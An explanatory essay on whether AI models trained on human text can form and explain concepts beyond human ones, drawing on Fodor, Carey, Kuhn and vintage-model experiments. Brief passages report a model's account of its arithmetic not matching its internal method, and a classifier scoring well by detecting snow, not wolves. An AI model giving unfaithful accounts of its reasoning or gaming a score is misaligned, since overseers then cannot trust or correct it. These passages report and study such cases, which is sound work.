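# Whether an AI formed by human language can outgrow its concepts and explain what it finds

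## How an artificial learner takes its concepts from human language

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a very large collection of human writing. That writing already sorts the world into kinds, such as rivers and streams, debts and gifts, or prime and composite numbers, and the model takes its first categories from it. Yet by late 2026 language models were also producing results that no person had reached. One was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic obtained with the model Claude. The proof takes up 17 million lines of computer code, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026). Such results raise the question of whether a model trained on human writing can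 form categories that the writing lacked, and what people could then do with them.

### Word, concept and representation

A word is a sound or a string of characters. A concept is a way of grouping things that lets a thinker recognise cases, draw inferences and form new thoughts. The English word "small", the French "petit" and the Chinese "小" all express the same concept. Someone with that concept can pick out the small cup on a shelf, infer that it holds less tea than a larger one, and think of a small elephant without having seen one.

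A representation is whatever inside the thinker does the grouping. In a language model, which is a neural network, it is a pattern of numbers that makes up the network's internal activity at some stage of processing a text. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, including English, French and Chinese. Each time, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active. These triggered a feature for largeness, which the network then turned into a word in the language of the question. So the representation of smallness is not tied to any one language's word for it, as one would expect of something that functions as a concept.

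A model can also use a representation when the corresponding word appears nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A pattern linked to "spider" became active, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such patterns make up less than a tenth of the network's internal activity, and Claude is less able to report on the rest. The method finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern that makes that word more likely later on, so it would miss a grouping that has no word. The term *machine concept* covers any grouping that an AI system uses internally, whether or not people have a word for it.

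### What a network learns by predicting text

The training program cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers, passes these through its layers, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that the human author actually wrote, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and goes on to the next token. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

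The network acquires categories without being given a list of them, because they lower the penalty. French writers call a river that reaches the sea a *fleuve* and one that flows into another river a *rivière*. Nothing about the water makes this distinction necessary, and English speakers manage without it. But a network that has to guess the next word in a French geography book will guess better if its internal activity differs between the two cases, so training pushes it towards making the same distinction as French authors. An *inherited concept* is one that a learner acquired in this way and did not work out for itself.

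Even the newest AI systems are still built on prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

Language models trained only on text pick up a good deal of the human system of concepts, at least for everyday objects. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had them supply the word described, in this case "moon". The open model LLaMA3-70B named the right word for about 80 per cent of the descriptions when given one worked example, and for about 89 per cent when given 24. The researchers then measured how close together the model's internal representations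 of different concepts lay, and compared these distances with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are in meaning. The rank correlation was 0.78, against 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers.

Language models reproduce people's abstract concepts less faithfully. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) took an experiment that psychologists had run on people and repeated it on 21 language models. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns, asked what came to mind for each, and sorted the answers into four types: bodily and sensory, emotional, social, and verbal association. They then checked whether the nouns that drew a given type of answer from people also drew it from models. The correlation between two groups of people is above 0.9, but no model's correlation with people was above 0.38, and larger models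 did no better. The models relied on verbal association and gave few emotional answers, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

The same models came within about 0.1 of the human level when the researchers asked them to rate words directly on dimensions of this sort. So the models have the information but do not use it unprompted as people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found a related distortion in emotion words. Eight models reproduced the broad layout of human emotion concepts, but they placed instances of the same emotion closer together and different emotions further apart than people did. Both experiments cast doubt on the assumption that a model which uses a human word competently must have the human concept behind it, though neither found a category foreign to people.

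### Training for results

After text prediction, developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, gets a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Here the yardstick changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave an unusually bare example. Its researchers took a text predictor and set it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct, with a further reward for laying the answer out in the required format. The training rule then compared each attempt with its group:

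*advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and each correct one scores 1, the average is 0.25. A correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. The score does not depend on whether the reasoning resembles human writing. The researchers chose this deliberately, because they held that a model made to replicate human reasoning can do no better than its human examples. The model's success rate on a well-known American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

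Human writing still constrains such a model somewhat, because the training rule penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy, which at the outset is the text predictor itself. But the researchers replaced the copy with the latest version every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so the constraint to stay close to the original weakened as training went on. One visible effect was that the model began to mix English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning. When the company later added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became easier to read and performance fell slightly. The model was combining two vocabularies it had inherited, so the mixing is not evidence of new concepts. It does show that making a model's text more like human writing can reduce its success at a task, which gives a learner some reason to depart from what it inherited.

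AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. It therefore developed any concepts it shares with human players on its own, whereas a language model starts with concepts from human language.

### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used two overlapping circles to compare human and machine concepts in a lecture reported in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). One circle, H, contains the concepts that humans have, and the other, M, contains those that machines have. Together they form three regions: shared concepts, human-only concepts and machine-only concepts.

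Kim's standard example of the machine-only region is the 37th move of a 2016 Go game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found AlphaGo's move very strange, and it turned the game. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which adopts Kim's picture, notes that superhuman ability can come from computing power, from new reasoning over existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people do not have. The example is weaker than its fame suggests, because a surprising move could come from any of these, and only the last clearly calls for a machine-only concept.

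Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the network combines the results. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead describes the school method of carrying the one. It learned that explanation from human writing, but text prediction alone can, it seems, also give a network methods that its texts never described.

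Drawing human and machine concepts as overlapping circles also makes their boundaries look sharper than they are. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts that look shared would differ between people and machines on careful inspection. The results on abstract nouns and emotions support this, so overlap is probably better thought of as a matter of degree.

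Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may narrow as machines approach human ability, but will widen again once a machine can do what no human can. Measurements so far do not settle the matter. Larger models rate words more as people do, but their free associations are no more humanlike than those of smaller models, and neither test covers subjects where the machine knows more than the people testing it.

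### Revising, expressing, checking

Three questions follow about a learner that starts with most of its concepts in or near the overlap.

Can an artificial learner revise the concepts it inherited, moving beyond those it shares with humans to ones only machines have? The answer depends on how much change counts as revision, which ranges from forming a new belief to replacing a framework.

*Can it express the result to people?* The answer depends on whether people can learn a machine-only concept, which would add it to H and so to the overlap. In a 2023 talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim compared the task to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. English has no equivalent, and Kim thought that a foreigner would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to grasp it properly. The concept is still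 expressible, if "expressible" means that people can learn to use it themselves through definition, examples or practice.

*Can people check it?* This question, which concerns claims more than concepts, is whether people can have good grounds for accepting a machine's finding while some of the concepts or reasoning behind it are still machine-only.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Suppose a model trained on hospital records groups together patients whose pulse rises at night while their temperature falls, and predicts that they will need surgery. If medicine has no word for these patients, the concept is new, but a nurse could learn it from that description, and a hospital could test the prediction on next year's patients. Now suppose the model outputs the claim that the digit of pi in position 10^(10^100) is a 7. The claim uses only old ideas and a schoolchild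 can follow it, but nobody can check it, because every known way of computing the digit takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Move 37 differs from both examples. AlphaGo's win gave people some reason to trust the move, but Kim said seven years later that players still did not know how to generalise it.

### Why shared concepts matter for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values. In their example, a young child and an adult divide juice between a tall thin glass and a short wide one. The child does not yet have the concept of volume and believes the taller glass holds more, so although both may want a fair division, they will disagree about which division is fair. Instructions to an AI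 system can fail in the same way. "Do not mislead the customer" restrains a system only to the extent that the acts it classes as misleading match those the speaker had in mind.

Correction also depends on shared concepts, because people have to recognise that something has gone wrong before they can put it right. Kim suggested that the behaviour people are least prepared for is likely to come from the machine-only region. Kim offered no measurement to support this conjecture, but it is plausible because people do not watch for what they have no concept of. Kim also said that alignment would be easier, though still not easy, if the two circles coincided. People would still have to decide which values to give the system.

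A score does not determine which concept a system used to earn it. This weakens the objection that people often correct a system without sharing its concepts, by penalising bad results and rewarding good ones, as reinforcement learning does on a large scale. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. If every wolf in the training pictures stands in snow, and no other animal does, a classifier that detects snow scores as well as one that detects wolves, until someone shows it a wolf on grass.

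## What counts as revising a concept

A naturalist who stops counting whales as fish changes their mind about whales more than someone who learns that whales breathe air. The *grades of revision* are a four-step scale for such changes.

| Grade | What changes | Example | Can the old vocabulary state the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New belief | A claim made with existing concepts | Whales are warm-blooded | Yes |
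| New defined term | A short name for a combination of existing concepts | "Baleen whale", for a whale that filters its food through plates in its mouth | Yes, at greater length |
| Redrawn boundary | What a concept covers, through splitting or merging | Whales leave the fish and join the mammals | Only if "fish" changes its meaning |
| Replaced framework | A group of concepts that depend on one another | Naturalists group animals by common descent instead of by habitat and build | No, several words have to change together |

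Language models form new beliefs whenever they train on new text, and they will define a new term on request. Whether a model can outgrow its inherited concepts therefore depends mainly on whether it can redraw their boundaries or replace the frameworks they belong to.

In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn explained why moving a concept's boundary is more than adding a belief. Words for kinds, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet", follow what he called the no-overlap principle, which says that two kinds may share members only if one is a subdivision of the other. No dog is also a cat, for example. So when people meet an animal that seems to belong to two separate kinds, as the egg-laying, milk-producing platypus did, they have to redesign part of the classification rather than just add a word.

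Kuhn's astronomical example is the word "planet". For followers of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, the Sun and the Moon were planets and the Earth was not. For Copernicus the Earth was a planet and the Sun was not. "Planets travel around the sun" is therefore not a new fact about the things that Ptolemy's followers called planets, since the Sun was one of them and cannot travel around itself. By 1990 Kuhn was defining scientific revolutions as developments that require a change of this sort in some local area of the vocabulary. Most words keep their meaning through a revolution, which is why the two sides can still argue. (Whether one side can translate the other's claims is a question about expression, and comes later.)

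*Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) draws a similar line in developmental psychology, between belief revision and conceptual change, and describes two main forms of conceptual change. In *differentiation*, one concept splits into two and the original is no longer used. In *coalescence*, things that used to belong to quite different kinds come under one concept. Young children, for example, have a single notion of heaviness where adults have weight and density, and they are confident that a small piece of styrofoam weighs nothing. They also do not group solid objects, liquids and air together as matter. Carey holds that the two changes go together, with children coming to see weight as a property of all matter, however small the piece, at about the time they separate it from density. If that is right, redrawing a concept's boundary and replacing a framework differ only in how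 many neighbouring concepts have to change.

Carey's evidence for an undifferentiated concept is that a child makes the same kind of mistake across many tasks, such as sorting, ordering and measuring. Consistency across tasks is a useful standard for machines too. Sorting, predicting and inferring in a new way across many tasks is much stronger evidence that a model has revised a concept than coining a word.

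In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguishes three forms of creativity and holds that AI can model all of them. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within the rules of an existing style or theory, and transformational creativity changes those rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. These forms only partly match the grades, because they describe how an idea comes about rather than how much it changes. Combining and exploring will usually produce new beliefs and defined terms, and transformation seems to correspond to redrawn boundaries and replaced frameworks, but a combination can also replace a framework. Darwin's did, and it drew on two familiar ideas, the breeder's selection of animals and Malthus's argument about population growth.

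It is also hard to say where exploration stops. If the rules of a style can vary, then changing them is just exploring a larger space of possible rules. The best-known argument that nobody ever learns a new concept relies on much the same idea. That argument is easier to judge after looking at a real case of conceptual change.

### How heat and temperature came apart

The Accademia del Cimento, a society of experimenters, began work in Florence in 1657. Its published record, the *Saggi di naturali esperienze fatte nell'Accademia del cimento*, describes a thermometer made from a glass sphere and tube containing alcohol. The makers marked the alcohol's level in snow and in summer heat, and divided the interval into 100 parts. A modern reader would naturally assume they were measuring temperature.

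Marianne Wiser and Carey concluded in a 1983 study that the Florentines had a single notion, "degree of heat", which combined features of the modern concepts of heat and temperature. It was an intensity, like temperature, so a body with more of it felt hotter, but it was also a power to produce effects, like heat, so a source with more of it melted more ice. The experimenters thought that some sources sent out heat and others sent out cold, and they studied what each did to the bodies that received it. They often recorded how fast and how far the alcohol moved instead of the level at which it settled.

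This notion works well as long as the bodies are alike. A kilogram of water at 60 °C both feels hotter and melts more ice than a kilogram at 30 °C. The notion fails when the amounts differ. A red-hot steel needle weighing a gram is far hotter than a bath of warm water, but it can melt only a gram or so of ice, while the bath can melt about 50 kilograms. We can't say which has the greater degree of heat, because the notion treats how hot a body is and how much ice it can melt as a single quantity.

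Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature by studying melting. In modern units, mixing 1 kg of water at 0 °C with 1 kg of water at 80 °C gives 2 kg of water at 40 °C. If the cold kilogram is ice, also at 0 °C, the result is about 2 kg of water near 0 °C. The hot water has cooled by 80 degrees, but the thermometer shows almost no warming anywhere. Anyone who believes a thermometer measures all the heat in a body would have to conclude that a large amount of heat has vanished.

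Black's explanation was that the heat had gone into the ice and melted it without making it any hotter. Black called this *latent heat*, and the sums work out:

*heat given up by the water = 1 kg × 4.19 kJ per kg per degree × 80 degrees ≈ 335 kJ*

*heat needed to melt the ice = 1 kg × 334 kJ per kg = 334 kJ*

Temperature is now what a thermometer measures, and heat is a separate quantity that passes from one body to another. When two equal buckets of water at 40 °C are poured together, the temperature stays at 40 °C, but the combined water can give up twice as much heat as one bucket could.

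This is differentiation, so it at least redraws a boundary. The change also involved coalescence, because cold came to be understood as the loss of heat rather than a thing in its own right. Carey describes the episode as a change from a source-and-recipient theory to the caloric theory, on which heat is a fluid that flows between bodies. The Florentines could not have made the change just by defining a new term, because the definition of heat used in the sums above depends on temperature, and nobody can use temperature in a definition until they have separated it from heat. This leaves open how anyone separated the two.

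### Fodor's argument that learning adds no concepts

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that nobody can learn a concept that their existing concepts cannot express. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) distinguishes three versions of his argument, from 1975, 1981 and 2008.

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what falls under it and test them against experience.
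2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts the learner already has.
3. A correct hypothesis about what falls under the new concept therefore already expresses that concept.
4. So the learner could express the concept before learning it, and learning never increases what a learner can express.

A thinker's *expressive power* is the range of thoughts it can build from basic concepts and ways of combining them. In a typical laboratory experiment, people look at shapes and work out which ones the experimenter calls "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. A participant needs the concepts SMALL, RED and OR to test that hypothesis. The participant finds out which of the available combinations of concepts goes with the word. Fodor called this fixing a belief, not learning a concept. Rule and Piantadosi compare his claim to the fact that no program written in Python lets the language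 express anything it could not express before.

So far the argument allows people to build complex concepts from simple ones. In 1981 Fodor added the premise that almost no everyday concept has a definition. "Prime number" has one, but philosophers have had little success defining "dog" or "chair". If DOG and CARBURETTOR are not combinations of simpler concepts, then by the argument above nobody can learn them, and they must be innate. In 2008 Fodor dropped this premise as unnecessary and argued that nobody can learn even GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, because anyone who can entertain the hypothesis needed to learn it already has the concept.

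Most readers find the conclusion incredible, and in 1981 Fodor wrote, "I am not convinced myself." The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen carburettors. The objection is stronger for a neural network, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) typically start out random, and nobody put a concept of carburettors in them. But an incredible conclusion shows only that the argument has gone wrong somewhere. To know what an artificial learner can do, we need to know which premise is wrong.

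### Learning without hypotheses

The premise that all concept learning consists of testing hypotheses looks the weakest. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, gives the example of the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. The star nearest the pole changes over thousands of years, so evolution could not have built in its position. The nestling registers which part of the night sky stays still while the rest turns, and stores the pattern of stars there. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned about a different point, the birds later steered by that point. The bird has a mechanism that forms a representation of north from seeing the sky turn, without considering several candidates and rejecting all but one.

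Fodor's defenders can reply that a stored star pattern is hardly a concept, or that the bird had a concept of north all along and only learned where to look. Rule and Piantadosi think the case is ambiguous for these reasons. Carey answers with a case closer to human thought. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time forms a concept of *that kind of animal*, and can wonder what such animals eat, without first having a definition of "kangaroo". But the person does need a general notion of a kind of animal, so the new concept fits into a category they already have. Heat and temperature are a harder case, because the existing categories themselves had to change.

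### How a child gets to five

For these harder cases Carey proposes a process called *bootstrapping*, with which she challenges the premise that learners can state hypotheses only in concepts they already have. The learner first picks up a set of words or symbols and how they relate to each other, with little idea of what they mean. The symbols serve as placeholders that gain meaning later, as the learner matches their structure to something already familiar.

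The fullest example is number, which Carey (2004) follows stage by stage in *Bootstrapping & the Origin of Concepts*. Infants have two ways of dealing with quantity before they can speak. One is approximate. At about seven months they can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. The other keeps track of individual objects, but only up to three. One-year-olds who watch three objects go into a box reach in until they have all three, but if they watch four go in, they may stop after taking out one. Neither ability can represent a number like five exactly.

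At about two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" while touching objects, but the list means no more to them than "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". A child at this stage will hand over one penny on request, but when asked for two, three or five will grab a handful, no bigger for "five" than for "two". About six to nine months later the child understands "two", and some months after that "three". The child then notices that going one word further in the list goes with having one more object, and concludes that whenever a number word stands for *n* things, the next word stands for *n* + 1. This gives an exact meaning to "five" and to every later word the child can recite.

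Children who have reached this point behave differently in other tasks too. If they hand over the wrong number of objects, they count, see the error, and add or remove some. Children who have not reached it almost always add more, even when they have just counted too many. Language seems to affect the timing. Chinese and Japanese do not mark singular and plural as English does, and children who speak them learn the counting list just as early but grasp "one" several months later.

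According to Carey, scientists also bootstrap. Kepler didn't know what the Sun emitted that moved the planets, but he named it *vis motrix* and gave the term content by comparing it with light and magnetism. This concept was an ancestor of Newton's gravity. Black's case fits the same description at least loosely, because a quantity that no thermometer registers can be given a symbol and used in calculations before anyone knows what the symbol refers to.

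A defender of Fodor will object that the child who concludes "next word, one more" must already be able to think *one more*. *Fodor on Concepts* (2013) states the general objection that induction always selects from a space of hypotheses and so cannot enlarge that space. Georges Rey, in *Innate and Learned* (2014), likewise argues that analogy and bootstrapping presuppose the expressive power they are supposed to explain. For Rey, a thinker possesses a concept if they have the potential to end up using it, and manifests it if they can use it now. On this view, bootstrapping only makes manifest a concept the thinker already possesses.

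Carey replies that possession in this sense is trivial, since everyone agrees that people had the potential to acquire whatever concepts they later acquired. We still need to explain how a child who could not think about exactly seven things becomes able to, which is a change in what is manifest. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the child gets there by combining old concepts. A computer model by Piantadosi and colleagues did get there by combining old concepts. It started with concepts for sets of one, two, three and four things, the order of the number words and a rich stock of logical operations. It evaluated over 11,000 hypotheses and passed through roughly the same stages as children.

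Carey objects to the model because nobody has shown that toddlers have this much logic. But Carey also says that if they do have enough to express arithmetic, she would have to give up the claim that bootstrapping increases expressive power in this case. So the dispute about number depends on how much logic small children start with, which is still unknown. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination* (2011), also doubts Carey's account. Bootstrapping may be how children learn number, but it is not yet a clear counterexample to Fodor.

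### What happens when a network adjusts its weights

A neural network is a clearer counterexample, because engineers know what it starts with and exactly how it learns. The training program changes each weight by a simple rule:

*new weight = old weight − step size × slope*

The slope is the rate at which the penalty for wrong predictions would rise if that weight were slightly larger. A network that learns in this way to treat *fleuve* and *rivière* differently does not have to form the hypothesis that a *fleuve* reaches the sea, and computing a slope does not require a concept of rivers. But the network learns the distinction because the French texts it trained on use the two words differently, not by accident, as when someone acquires a concept from a blow to the head.

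Shea (2011), in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content*, suggests that this is the way out of Fodor's paradox in general. Fodor assumes that psychology can explain how someone acquires a concept only if each step follows rationally from what the earlier representations mean. If some steps do not, the paradox disappears. Fodor came close to agreeing. In the 2008 version, Fodor allows that people acquire concepts in two stages: they learn what typical examples are like, and then the brain produces a concept by a non-psychological process. Fodor refused to call the second stage learning, but that label does not affect whether a machine can acquire a new concept.

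Rule and Piantadosi set out a good reply on Fodor's behalf. A network's design fixes which weights it has and what values they can take. Each possible setting of the weights amounts to a hypothesis about how to respond to data, and all the settings were available from the start, so training only picks one of them.

But this reply uses "hypothesis" in a new sense. If a hypothesis is something the learner states in its own concepts, then networks learn without hypotheses, and the argument's opening premise is false. If any setting of the weights counts as a hypothesis, that premise is true, but the premise that learners can frame hypotheses only in concepts they already have becomes false, because a network with random weights has hardly any concepts. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense of "hypothesis".

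A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. Nearly every concept that such a network could ever have is somewhere among them, much as every 500-letter poem is somewhere among the possible strings of 500 letters. But a network doesn't have a concept just because some possible setting would give it that concept, just as a poet hasn't written a poem just because he has the alphabet. Picking out one possibility from so many takes a great deal of information, which the network gets from training.

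### Expressive power with limited memory

Fodor's conclusion may even be true in theory without mattering much in practice. Some computing systems are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Rule and Piantadosi argue that the human mind is one of them, and that if concepts are computations, people can already express every possible concept in principle and so have no expressive power left to gain. The same goes for an AI system that can write and run its own programs.

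Real thinkers, however, have limited time and memory. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, and a concept takes six basic symbols to state. The mind cannot state the concept. But if it gives one name to three of the symbols and another name to the other three, it can state the concept with two symbols and has room for three more. Rule and Piantadosi call this chunking, and point out that it lets a limited mind express things it could not express before.

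This makes new defined terms more important than the table of grades indicates. In principle, a learner could always replace a defined term with its definition, but if it did so every time, it would soon run out of working memory. A long enough series of definitions can lead a limited learner to concepts it could not have reached in one step. Definitions alone would not separate heat from temperature, however, because they don't change the boundaries of existing concepts.

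### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people changing their ideas from within to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never start afresh from the bottom. In the 1921 passage, reproduced on the quotation page *Otto Neurath*, the sailors must replace each beam as soon as they remove it, while the rest of the ship holds them up. With old beams and driftwood they can still give the ship an entirely new shape, "but only by gradual reconstruction". The heat example fits this well, because Black's thermometers came from people who did not distinguish heat from temperature, and he used them to show that the distinction was necessary.

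Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that real shipbuilders can replace planks only in a dock. This may be a problem with the metaphor when it is applied to people, but an artificial learner has something like a dock during training, when nobody has to rely on it and it can pass through stages at which it performs badly. Each adjustment still begins from the current weights rather than from nothing. A language model's old beams are the concepts it got from human text, and the driftwood is whatever comes from elsewhere, such as experimental results or automated checks of whether an answer is correct.

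After training, the developer usually leaves the weights unchanged, which puts the model closer to the position Fodor described. When it reasons in writing, it has to state its hypotheses in words it already has. It can define new terms and build on them, or introduce a symbol, as Kepler did, and work out its meaning later. Its internal activity also adapts to the text in its context, so it doesn't rely only on written hypotheses. But a lasting change to the categories it uses automatically requires a change to the weights.

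Fodor's argument therefore leaves only a loose limit, which is that no network can represent what its design rules out, however long it trains. Within that limit, the argument does not rule out a learner reaching any of the four grades, including a framework absent from its human texts. Experiments could test whether models actually do this. For example, researchers could give a model trained only on texts from before 1760 the results of mixing hot water with ice. If the model then correctly predicted melting, boiling and warming in new cases, and consistently distinguished the amount of heat from the thermometer reading, it would have redrawn the boundary, even if it still used the one word "heat" for both.

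## Experiments with models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a harder test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that he suggested training a language model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

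Passing the Hassabis test would mean replacing a framework. In Newton's physics, gravity is a force that bodies exert on each other across a fixed space, and time passes at the same rate everywhere. In general relativity, matter bends space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest possible path. The meanings of "gravity", "space", "time" and "straight" all change together.

But the date gives the model a long head start. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and noticed that a falling person does not feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allows. In a 1911 paper, Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. General relativity gives about 1.75, so an examiner could tell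 a model that had only absorbed the 1911 paper from one that had gone further.

A *vintage language model* is one trained only on text written before a chosen year. An ordinary model's training data includes Einstein's work, so a correct answer might come from memory. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling such a model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge. If the training data contains nothing written after 1911, a later concept that the model uses consistently must be its own work. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be too small, or trained on too little text, to do physics at all.

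### Physics up to 1900

The most direct attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. It uses a language model called GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of old text. Hla trained it further on physics books and question-and-answer examples, then used reinforcement learning. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that received evidence about the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay, and had to reason about why nineteenth-century physics could not explain it. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and a later one scored higher.

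In one answer, the model explained the photoelectric effect (the release of electrons from a metal when light falls on it) by proposing that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets, or quanta. But 张 reports that the model mostly failed, usually imitating the wording of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

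Einstein's concept does much more than divide light into pieces. Each packet carries an energy proportional to the light's frequency, which gives

*energy of the fastest electrons = h × frequency − energy needed to leave the metal*

where *h* is a constant of nature. An electron needs about 2.3 electronvolts to leave sodium. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts and a packet of red light about 1.8, so a faint violet lamp frees electrons from sodium while a bright red one frees none. A model that had the concept would predict this, and would use the same *h* to explain the colours of glowing bodies. The idea of independent pulses predicts neither, and Newton had already described light as a stream of particles. On this evidence the model formed a new belief in old terms, which is the lowest grade of revision.

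Later text may have influenced even that belief. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version of the model, reports that the standard version's 22 billion training tokens include some material from after 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also notes that GPT-1900 was trained to follow instructions using answers written by a modern language model. Such answers can pass on modern ways of explaining things even if they never mention a modern discovery.

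Hla's choice of prompts also helped the model. Physicists in 1900 had plenty of unexplained observations, and we know only in hindsight that these three were the ones to worry about. Hla gave the model one of the main steps towards general relativity, Einstein's thought experiment in which a passenger in a lift cannot tell whether the floor presses on their feet because of gravity or because the lift is accelerating. And if a scorer knows modern physics, reinforcement learning passes some of that knowledge to the model through the scores. All this help would have made a success less impressive, but the model mostly failed anyway, probably mainly because it is weak. Luo and colleagues found that the basic GPT-1900 answered 36.7 per cent of a set of easy multiple-choice school science questions correctly, when guessing would give about 25 per cent.

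### Larger models and later text

The model talkie has 13 billion parameters, about four times as many as GPT-1900, and learned from 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests asking such a model for inventions that came soon after its cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, but the results it gives are for simpler tasks.

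In one of these, they measured how surprising talkie found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from different decades:

*surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives to the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes*

Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. So talkie does lack some knowledge of the later world, which the test requires. But the measure does not separate unfamiliar events from unfamiliar words, and low surprise would not show that the model had formed a later concept.

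Programming comes closer to the question, because in 1930 a "computer" was usually a person employed to do calculations. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few working Python programs and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. Larger models did better, though still far worse than models trained on the web, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. Given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a real achievement for a model trained on text that contained no programs. But the result is again a new belief, about what a certain string of symbols will do. It didn't require a new concept, because arithmetic books of the period explain that subtraction undoes addition, and the examples supplied the rest.

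Later text got into talkie in two ways. The makers' filter for anachronisms missed some documents, and Levine and colleagues found that the model knew of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used modern Claude models to train talkie to converse, one to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, a smaller version of talkie spoke in lists, as a modern chatbot does.

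Luo and colleagues took more care over this second route when they built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. When they taught it to answer questions, every example answer could use only words from an old source passage and a short list of words like "the" and "this". They tested for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia. After dropping events whose description revealed the year and those a modern model could not explain, they asked several vintage models about the remaining 1,744. In the table, the lower figure counts only answers with the right year and correct further information, and the higher one does not require the year.

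| Model | Last year of text | Events recalled from before the cutoff | Events recalled from after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |

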